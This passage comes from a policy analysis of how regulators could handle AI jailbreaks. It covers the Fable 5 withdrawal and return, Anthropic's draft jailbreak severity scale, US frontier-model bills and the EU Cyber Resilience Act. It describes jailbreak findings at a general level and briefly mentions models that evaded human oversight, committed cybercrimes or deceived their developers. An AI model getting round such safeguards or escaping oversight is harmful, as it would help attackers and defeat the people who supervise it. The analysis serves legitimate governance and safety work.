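Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection. Kahn relays an unnamed source's claim that the company's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", had made things worse. A published severity standard wouldn't remove this kind of suspicion, but outsiders could check decisions against it.

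### The terms of return

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it has weaker safeguards. On 26 June, Commerce dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This sequence makes sense for an export control, which is mainly about who gets the technology. Giving a less protected model to a small group of known users can be safer than giving a better protected one to the whole public.

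Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) says Anthropic had committed to proactively looking for and addressing security risks, working with the government on protocols for these and future models, and reporting malicious activity.

Lutnick kept the right to bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change", according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. The second condition is so broad that a new jailbreak could trigger it even if Anthropic had kept every commitment, and the published wording sets no threshold for how serious the jailbreak would have to be. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, treats the withdrawal of the licence requirement as the end of the immediate crisis,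 with the underlying policy still unsettled.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too general to help an attacker. Like OpenAI's 0% on CyberGym, this figure covers only the attack the patch was built for.

Anthropic said the patch's classifier would flag more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, but gave no number. Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was probably too pessimistic about whether a classifier could block the technique, but right about the side effects. After the model returned, she published another post arguing that it was still slowing defenders down.

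Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's comparison. If the comparison is right, the classifier did little to keep this help from attackers, even if it satisfied the government.

According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers had a high opinion of safeguards that its export bureau had found too risky. The two judgements could still be consistent, since strong safeguards might not be enough for a model this capable. But Commerce never published a standard for how strong the safeguards had to be.

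Anthropic also made promises that look like parts of a certification system. It said it would give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also said that when it builds new safeguards in response to a significant jailbreak, it will share them for independent testing. This would amount to a retest after each important patch, although Anthropic did not say how soon the testing would happen or what would follow if the new safeguards failed.

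Anthropic said that, as of 30 June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that it expected people to keep finding minor and narrow ones. It opened a programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne for researchers to submit them. Anthropic later released a successor, Fable 5.1, which again has extra cyber and biology safeguards, alongside a less restricted Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. A certification system would need a rule for successors, since they could fix the old model's weaknesses or introduce new ones.

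### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale grades jailbreaks at five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

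An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score is for help that is as good as a domain expert's work, or that greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused. If the score is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
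- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder keeps confidential, scores zero.

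Assessors can raise the provisional level but cannot lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already produced something dangerous, such as a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, if no patch is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with other known problems. This rule limits how far a developer can understate a bad result, although a developer that does its own scoring still has a lot of discretion in choosing the four numbers.

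The examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) range from help with a textbook attack from common tutorials (CJS-0) to a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (CJS-4). One example involves Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability made public in December 2021 that affected very widely used logging software.

Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find the Log4Shell vulnerability. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been severe because the capability gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak provides no gain and is rated CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing.

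The rule against lowering a score does not seem to prevent this fall, because it applies to the level calculated in a given assessment, and a new assessment would start from the tools available at that time. A regulator that adopted the scale would have to specify how often to repeat the assessment and whether an old CJS-4 score stays on the record after other tools catch up.

A limit based on the scale would make a developer's compliance depend on other companies' products. If a rule allowed no jailbreak above CJS-2, a model with a CJS-3 jailbreak could return to compliance without a patch because a competitor had released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. A compliant model could also fall out of compliance without any new discovery if someone leaked a confidential technique and the jailbreak's discoverability score rose.

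This is partly sensible, because blocking help that anyone can get elsewhere does little good and can hinder defenders, as with Fable 5. But Log4Shell is a favourable example, because defenders now also have the scanners and the patch. If several companies' models could all find new vulnerabilities that defenders had not fixed, each jailbreak might score low on capability gain even though the total danger had risen.

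In June, the scale would have helped mainly by showing the two sides what they needed to test. If Anthropic was right that many weaker models could do the same work, the Amazon jailbreak was probably CJS-0, however easy it was to use. If officials were right that it gave users access to Mythos's full abilities, it belonged near the top of the scale. An independent tester with the paper and access to the models could have made good progress in a few days on finding out which side was right.

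### How the CNAS proposal differs

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS published its four axes for grading jailbreaks: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. They partly overlap with Anthropic's.

| Question | CJS scale | CNAS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work for? | Breadth, within cyber | Universality, within and across domains |
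| Does it keep working in long autonomous tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponisation | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is the most useful addition. AISI got single answers from Fable 5 within hours, needed about two more days to get several malicious steps in a row, and had not reliably completed long tasks by release. On the CNAS axes, each stage would count as a more serious jailbreak than the last. On the CJS scale, an assessor might record the change under breadth or capability gain, but could miss it.

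Anthropic's draft CJS scale is more precise in other respects, with numbered levels and a rule for combining the axes, whereas CNAS leaves the assessor to decide how to weigh them. But the CJS scale covers only cyber misuse and would need a companion scale for biology, while CNAS covers jailbreaks that work across several domains.

The larger difference is that CNAS wants the government to decide how to respond to each reported jailbreak, through a standing process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. The agencies would reproduce the jailbreak, test it and its variants on models from across the industry, and assess the risk. The government would then choose a proportionate response, from a patch or broader changes to the safeguards to identity checks or the end of public access. It could also help likely targets strengthen their security. Testing across the industry would have directly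 addressed the dispute over whether Fable 5 was doing anything special.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) also objects to letting companies control a scale that grades their own models. It recommends an independent standards group such as OWASP instead. The newsletter's writer helped found OWASP's AI scoring system. The article draws on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and was one of the systems Anthropic modeled the CJS scale on. CVSS base scores leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and how exposed the affected system is, so security teams that relied on them often fixed the wrong flaws first.

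The newsletter describes a similar gap in the jailbreak scale. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model with access to a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot, but none of the four axes directly measures this. A regulator could add deployment as a fifth axis, though one model would then have a different score for each customer. It may be simpler to grade the jailbreak once and vary the response by deployment.

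### Which response times Anthropic promised

Anthropic's only promise about response speed is that it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It gives the example of a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. The company is also setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

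The promise sets no deadline for confirming a jailbreak's severity or for finishing the patch. Confirming severity could be the slowest step when the finder and the developer disagree, as they did in June. Anthropic promised no specific response time for less severe jailbreaks, only that it would investigate significant ones quickly and notify the government. It also did not say when it would take a model offline.

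CNAS wants a faster response to higher risks, but it does not set deadlines either. The only specific deadline in the episode was the 90 minutes that, by Anthropic's account, the government allowed for taking the models down. That may be reasonable for switching off a model during an active attack, but it is far too short to reproduce a disputed jailbreak, compare it with what other models can do, and train and test a new classifier. That work took Anthropic and the government up to 18 days.

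## Bills in the US Congress to approve frontier models

No US statute gives the government a dedicated power to withdraw an unsafe AI model, which is why Commerce had to use export rules against Fable 5. Members of Congress have put forward three bills that would create such a power, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft. None was law in early December 2026.

Only the MONITOR Act would make the government approve a model before release. The other proposals rely on evaluators and a power to stop a model in an emergency.

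| Proposal | Before release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | The government could block dangerous models |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Published safety framework and risk report | The Commerce Secretary, after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Safety framework and outside evaluation | The government, in the face of serious and immediate danger |
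| Anthropic's draft | Testing and independent evaluation | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |

### What developers have to do now

The executive order of 2 June 2026 sets firm deadlines for federal agencies, but developers' cooperation is voluntary, including giving the government early access to their models. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, lists a deadline of 1 August for a classified benchmarking process that decides which systems count as "covered frontier models". The benchmarks measure a model's hacking ability, which a new jailbreak does not alter, so a jailbreak would not change the model's status.

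According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), the order also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI developers and infrastructure operators can coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and distributing patches. Because it deals with software flaws, the clearinghouse isn't clearly suited to handling gaps in a model's safeguards. It could still have many more flaws to handle if a jailbroken model found new ones.

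Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor already hired could retest a model soon after a new jailbreak appeared, if the contract covered retesting.

State law is stricter about reporting. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, sets a general deadline of 72 hours.

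A jailbreak that has done no harm generally doesn't have to be reported in either state. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control as critical incidents only if they lead to death or injury. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and cases where a model deceives its own developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies the requirement of actual harm as a difference between the state laws and an early federal draft.

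SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A jailbreak that helped someone steal $100 million might therefore not be reportable. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would not have been reportable, based on the public evidence.

### The MONITOR Act: approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in December 2026. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime for advanced models, run by a new regulator in the Commerce Department. They think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

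Of the four proposals, this bill is the closest to certification, so the example model's problem applies to it most directly. To respond to a new jailbreak technique that appears after approval, the regulator needs either a condition attached to the approval or a separate power to intervene. The bill would let the government block dangerous models, but a jailbreak can cause a model to exceed a robustness limit without making it dangerous enough to block.

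Approval would also give the regulator some informal leverage. A developer that released models as often as OpenAI did in 2026 would need a new approval every few months, and each time the regulator could test the new model against the latest jailbreaks and ask what the developer had done about the old one. These reviews are a reasonable substitute for a fixed retest date while releases are frequent, but they would do little about an old model that stays on sale after its developer stops releasing new ones.

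Schiff has also argued for continuous oversight. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he called for a law requiring every AI company to have independent monitors inside it to evaluate and report risks. Such monitors could learn of a new jailbreak as soon as the company did.

### The FRONTIER Act: licensed assessors

The FRONTIER Act would license assessors but not models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it took the frontier-oversight core of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The July version would have overridden stronger state laws, but Trahan has since revised the bill and it no longer does. Other terms may have changed too. Hashim and colleagues call the revised version the least prescriptive of the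 three bills in Congress.

The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains how the July version would work. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards and procedures keep catastrophic risk acceptable, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. This standard is much looser than a 1% limit on attack success, because a model with a known universal jailbreak could pass if its benefits were large enough.

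The government doesn't approve models, so there is no approval to expire. Instead, the IVO must report at least every six months. The new technique appeared four months after the example model's release. If the IVO reported at release, its next required report could be two months away, although it could choose to report sooner.

The discovery of a jailbreak would not by itself trigger a review. The House text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a developer to publish a new risk report after a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how it deploys the model, such as a new feature or the release of the weights. An outsider's discovery of a jailbreak doesn't change the deployment. The discovery also isn't clearly a critical safety incident. The July text no longer requires an injury for a loss of control to count as one, but it doesn't define "loss of control". A jailbroken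 model is doing what its user asks, so the phrase probably doesn't cover it.

An attack discovered after verification may put the IVO at greater risk than the developer. Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified failed to keep risk acceptable. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to make the fix was to blame. Read literally, this defence would not help an IVO whose client patched the jailbreak promptly, because the developer would not be at fault. The rule would give IVOs a strong reason to look for new attacks, but it might also lead good testers to leave the business.

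Some supporters want assessors to carry this kind of responsibility. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argued against writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place". He favours a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The House text partly does this by requiring each IVO to explain how its methods will keep up with changes in the technology.

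The July version of the bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaches of specific duties, such as reporting incidents, being truthful in risk reports and following one's own published safety framework. The later discovery of an attack is not itself an offence, but it could mean that a developer has violated its framework. For example, if a developer had promised to keep attack success below 1%, a new technique that succeeded 30% of the time would arguably put it in breach. Because of this risk, lawyers would presumably advise developers to promise less in their frameworks.

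### When Commerce could suspend a model under FRONTIER

The July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The threshold is about 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, close to the one in SB 53. An IVO that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

The Secretary could then issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. The time allowed for the fix would work as a patch deadline, but the summary doesn't give its length. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting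 it. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

It is hard to tell how many jailbreaks would meet this test. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the catastrophe doesn't have to be close. A universal jailbreak for cyber misuse might then qualify. AISI found such jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing. If a court insisted on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", few jailbreaks would qualify until someone was preparing an attack.

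The bill is also unclear about what happens when rival models offer the same help. For weapons, it counts only assistance that "is not publicly available", which would support Anthropic's argument that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. But a separate exemption for publicly accessible information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model (the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model), so a developer couldn't use it to excuse its model's answers by showing that a competitor's model gives them too. On Anthropic's CJS scale, by contrast, a jailbreak's score can fall to zero if a competitor's model gives the same help.

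No federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. This limit might not have prevented the order against Fable 5, since Lutnick based it on the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the model. A future Commerce Secretary could make the same argument and avoid the hearing and the written finding.

### The SAFE AI Act: evaluators inside companies and liability for harm

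Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy proposed the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, Jacobs promised civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". On its face, that wording could cover a jailbreak whose likely harm is well below $1 billion.

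A discussion draft followed within weeks. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. On-site evaluators could see jailbreak reports as they arrive and test each patch, which would avoid a repeat of the GPT-5.5 case, in which AISI never verified the final safeguards. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

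The liability rule's effect on jailbreaks depends on whose intention counts. Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a model and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The criminal intended the attack, but the developer did not. If the developer's intention counts, the hospital could claim compensation even if nobody knew of the jailbreak when the model went on sale. If the user's intention counts, the rule would mostly cover models that go wrong on their own. In either case, the rule would create no liability for a jailbreak that harmed no third party.

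### Anthropic's draft: a court decides

Anthropic's draft bill became public in October 2026, when Politico obtained a copy. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The government would have to prove its case in court.

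Evaluators would register with Commerce but would not need a licence. They would assess developers and their models periodically, and developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment, so one that discovered a serious jailbreak on the first day of a month-long assessment could apparently wait more than four weeks to report it. In the July FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the IVO determines that the risk exists, which makes more sense for a jailbreak that could spread in a day.

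In New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft, saying it would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. These requirements could all help find jailbreaks, but they would not oblige a court to act on a jailbreak that fell below the threshold.

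### The dispute over suspension powers

Supporters of a strong government power argue that companies cannot be trusted to stop their own products. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They pointed to models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a separate bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want both a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies.

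The same concern explains the reaction to Anthropic's draft. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Some safety advocates were "viscerally angry", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic called the wording on overriding state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, but that would not lower the threshold for blocking a model.

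Hashim's comparison looks right in practice. In June, the Commerce Department had Fable 5 taken offline in a day without going to court or publishing its evidence. The case for involving a court is that a judge would have asked for that evidence before users lost access.

A court could act quickly, since US judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so. Proof would be the harder problem, because in the first hours after a jailbreak appears, the government may know that it works but not what attackers could do with it. FRONTIER's provisional order suits that situation better than a court order, because the Secretary could act on a preliminary view and would then have 45 days to test the jailbreak properly. However, an official could use those 45 days against a company the administration dislikes, and the company wouldn't recover its lost sales by winning at the hearing.

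The Secretary could also reduce the disruption by restricting a model instead of suspending it. After a jailbreak, that might mean limiting access to known customers, as Commerce did when it let Mythos 5 return, or switching off long autonomous tasks until the developer has a patch.

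## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: duties to patch and report vulnerabilities after sale

The US proposals contain little about the usual case, in which someone finds a weakness in a product already on sale and the danger is real but not catastrophic. The EU has detailed rules for this case, although it wrote them for ordinary hardware and software. The Cyber Resilience Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers "products with digital elements" such as routers, baby monitors, password managers and operating systems. It has one set of requirements for the product at launch and another for how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities found later.

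The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. The launch requirements, the duty to patch and the fines will apply from 11 December 2027. On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published guidance (C(2026) 5252) on how it interprets the Act. The guidance isn't binding, but enforcement authorities and assessors will probably refer to it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

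### No known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch

The Act requires manufacturers to sell their products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". According to the compliance vendor Sorena AI's summary of the Commission's January 2026 FAQ, this is assessed case by case and the assessment can take existing protections into account. For an AI model, those protections would presumably include classifiers, so a model that would answer a harmful request on its own might meet the requirement if a classifier reliably blocked the answer.

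The test applies when the manufacturer places the product on the market, meaning its first supply in the EU. According to Sorena AI's *FAQ item index* (2026), a vulnerability found later does not require the manufacturer to reopen the decision, even if the buyer has not yet received the product. But Sorena AI infers from the Act and the FAQ that a manufacturer cannot launch with a known exploitable vulnerability and rely on a plan to patch it later. The Commission updated the FAQ in July 2026, but this reading probably still holds because it follows closely from the wording of the Act.

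For downloaded software, a March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* treats every copy of a version as placed on the market on the day the manufacturer first offers that version. If a version goes on sale on 1 January 2028, a copy bought two weeks later still counts as placed on the market on 1 January. A minor update does not change this date. With hardware, each unit has its own date, so a router that leaves the factory in June needs the patches available in June.

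This is close to the fixed-set reading of a robustness limit, where the set contains every attack known on launch day. The example model would pass because nobody knew about the new technique when the model went on sale.

If a jailbreak rule used this launch test, GPT-5.6 might not have passed so easily, because AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks up to launch. OpenAI would have had to show that it had blocked them or that they did not work in practice.

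A launch test based on known weaknesses also gives developers a reason not to look for new ones. A developer that invites AISI in for a month will know about more jailbreaks than one that tests for an afternoon. The Act partly deals with this by requiring a risk assessment before launch and regular testing afterwards. A jailbreak rule would probably also have to require a minimum amount of red-teaming before launch, since skilled testers can find new jailbreaks quickly.

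### The duty to patch after launch

Once a product is on sale, the Act requires its manufacturer to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", in relation to the risks they pose. This duty lasts for the support period, which is at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. In most cases, the manufacturer must provide security updates for free. It can stop patching an old version of its software after releasing a substantially modified one, but only if users can move to the latest version without paying for it or for new equipment. Under a similar rule for AI models, a developer that wanted to stop patching an old model might have to offer customers the new one at no extra cost.

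The manufacturer must also keep testing, though there is no fixed date for a retest. Under the Commission's guidance, as described by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, this means regularly reviewing whether new threats or newly discovered vulnerabilities require changes to the existing tests. Under a jailbreak rule copied from the Act, the developer of the example model would have to consider adding the new technique to its tests, even though the model had not changed.

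The Act requires manufacturers to patch vulnerabilities "without delay" but sets no fixed deadline for doing so. Its several precise deadlines are for reporting. "Without delay" could mean hours for a flaw that attackers are using against hospitals and weeks for a minor one. Some guidance for medical devices, by contrast, gives a number of days.

If a national authority finds that a product with a significant cybersecurity risk breaks the Act's requirements, it must order the manufacturer to fix, withdraw or recall the product by a deadline that is reasonable given the risk. The authority must also require action on a product that complies with the Act but poses both a significant cybersecurity risk and a risk to, for example, people's health or safety. A regulator with this power could order the developer of the example model to act without proving that the developer had done anything wrong.

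### The reporting deadlines

A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that it knows attackers are actively exploiting. It files the report on a single online platform, which sends it to a national cybersecurity response team and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Act sets three deadlines for reporting, which the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page also lists.

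| Report | Deadline | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The exploited vulnerability and the EU countries where the product is available |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The general nature of the vulnerability and exploit, and what the manufacturer and users can do |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Severity, impact, any information about the attacker, and details of the fix |

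The first two deadlines start at the same moment, so the fuller notification is due two days after the early warning. The third deadline, 14 days, starts only once a fix or mitigation exists. A manufacturer that took six months to produce one could therefore meet all three reporting deadlines, and would breach only the duty to patch "without delay".

The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and anything they can do to protect themselves. It must report severe incidents separately, such as an attacker putting malicious code into the update channel. The final report on an incident is due a month after the fuller notification.

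### What starts the reporting clock

A vulnerability is "actively exploited" when there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. The Act excludes discoveries made in good-faith testing. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, reports a clarification from Germany's cybersecurity agency that a published exploit does not count until someone observes an attacker using it.

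Most of the jailbreaks described so far would therefore not have triggered a similar reporting deadline. AISI and the bounty participants were testing in good faith, and Amazon's researchers seem to have been too. The exception could be a China-linked group's suspected use of Amazon's jailbreak. Anthropic said the White House never raised that suspected use with it. Under the Act, anyone may report an exploited vulnerability to a national response team, which must then tell the manufacturer without undue delay. A similar channel might have got the government's evidence to Anthropic if officials had been willing to use it.

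According to SCHUTZWERK's account of the guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware of active exploitation when an initial assessment establishes "with a reasonable degree of certainty" that attackers are exploiting its own product. A suspicious signal does not start the reporting period, but the manufacturer must assess it without delay. This prevents many reports of false alarms, but it also lets a slow manufacturer claim that it was not yet certain. The reporting platform does little to expose such delays. When it opened in September, it did not record when a manufacturer became aware of active exploitation, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Manufacturers have to prove the time from their own records.

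The reporting duty covers products that were on sale before it began, and it continues after the support period ends. A manufacturer does not have to report exploitation it knew about before 11 September 2026. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the manufacturer must report exploitation it learns of later, even if it knew about the vulnerability before that date.

### When a patch requires a new assessment

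A patch changes the product the manufacturer assessed before launch, which could put the original assessment in doubt. Under the Act, a product counts as new and may need another assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after sale that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose.

Security updates do not usually reach this threshold. One example in the Act is an update that changes a product's functions or performance solely to reduce a cybersecurity risk. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance has an exception for updates that introduce risks the original risk assessment did not foresee. An update might do this by substantially changing where data goes or adding an interface that outsiders can reach.

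Under the same rule, retraining a classifier to block the example model's new jailbreak would probably not require recertification, even if the classifier also blocked a larger number of harmless requests. Sending blocked requests to a different model for the first time might require it, because that changes where users' data goes. Fable 5 already did this at launch, so its July patch only increased the number of requests it redirected. Retraining the main model is harder to classify, since it can weaken other protections. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, did not refuse some requests that earlier models had refused.

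A product must also meet the launch test again after a substantial modification. A developer that knew about an unpatched jailbreak would have to fix it before releasing a major new feature. This could give developers that release new features often a useful incentive to fix jailbreaks.

### Fines for a late response

Breaches of the security requirements, the duty to handle vulnerabilities or the reporting duties carry the Act's largest fines, up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €500 million. The smallest companies do not face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The reporting duties have applied since September, but the Act's own fines for breaching them apply only from December 2027.

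Filing a report does not by itself increase a manufacturer's liability. If it did, manufacturers would have a reason to delay becoming "reasonably certain". A manufacturer could still owe compensation under the EU's separate product liability rules if its failure to provide a security update caused damage.

A vulnerability discovered later does not in itself violate the launch test. But the Act also requires manufacturers to design products with "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". An authority could argue that a very serious flaw, such as an easily guessed password, shows that the product never met this requirement. That argument would be weaker for the example model's jailbreak if the developer had tested thoroughly and nobody in the field had known about the technique.

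### Whether the Act already covers jailbreaks

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that "can be exploited by a cyber threat". A jailbreak is plainly a weakness in the ordinary sense, but it is less clear whether a cyber threat can exploit it, partly because the Act takes its definition of a cyber threat from another EU law.

The best argument that the Act covers jailbreaks comes from its discussion of high-risk AI, where manufacturers must consider attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter an AI system's "use, behaviour or performance", including through adversarial attacks. That wording easily includes agent hijacking, where the attacker is an outsider. In a jailbreak, though, the attacker is often a paying customer, and the victim may have no connection to the product. The customer has permission to use the system but not to get past its safeguards,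 so it is arguable whether they are "unauthorised".

The definition of active exploitation raises a similar problem. A criminal who jailbreaks a model on the developer's servers is arguably exploiting it without the owner's permission. But if the criminal downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, the criminal is the system's owner, so the owner has presumably given permission. That use might never be reportable, even though it could cause the same harm.

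Coverage also depends on how people reach the model. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance treats software as covered if users install it on their own devices, but not if it runs elsewhere and users only access it. Remote processing counts as part of an installed product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer either developed the remote software or was responsible for its development.

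| Way of using the model | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| The developer's own phone or desktop app | Covers the app and the model on the developer's servers |
| A chatbot used only through a web browser | Not covered, unless it supports another product's functions |
| Another company's installed app that calls the model | Covers the app, but probably treats the model as an outside dependency |

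The last row follows SCHUTZWERK's reading of a similar case, in which a product relies on generic third-party cloud storage. The app's manufacturer must still assess the risk that the outside service creates.

So the Act could cover a model with a given jailbreak when people use it through an app, but not when they use the same model through a website. This may make little practical difference for a developer that offers both, because a patch to the shared model protects both. It matters more for a company that sells access only through a browser or directly to other businesses. The EU's NIS2 directive has separate security rules for cloud services, but these mainly cover how the provider manages its own risks.

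Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, if a high-risk AI system is also a product with digital elements, its manufacturer can use compliance with the Act to show that the system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This does not extend to the AI Act's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness. A general chatbot is not automatically high-risk, so Article 12 settles little about the jailbreaks in this comparison. The European Commission's March draft left the relationship between the two laws to possible later guidance.

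It is therefore unclear whether a developer that offers an installed app has had to report exploited jailbreaks since September. The case that it has had to report agent hijacking is much stronger.

### The example model under a copied rule

Suppose a regulator copies the Act's mechanism into a rule on jailbreaks. The rule treats any jailbreak that succeeds more than 1% of the time as an exploitable vulnerability and keeps the Act's three reporting deadlines. The example model goes on sale on 1 March, and the new technique appears four months later.

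| Date | What happens | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The model goes on sale with no known jailbreak above 1% | The model passes the launch test |
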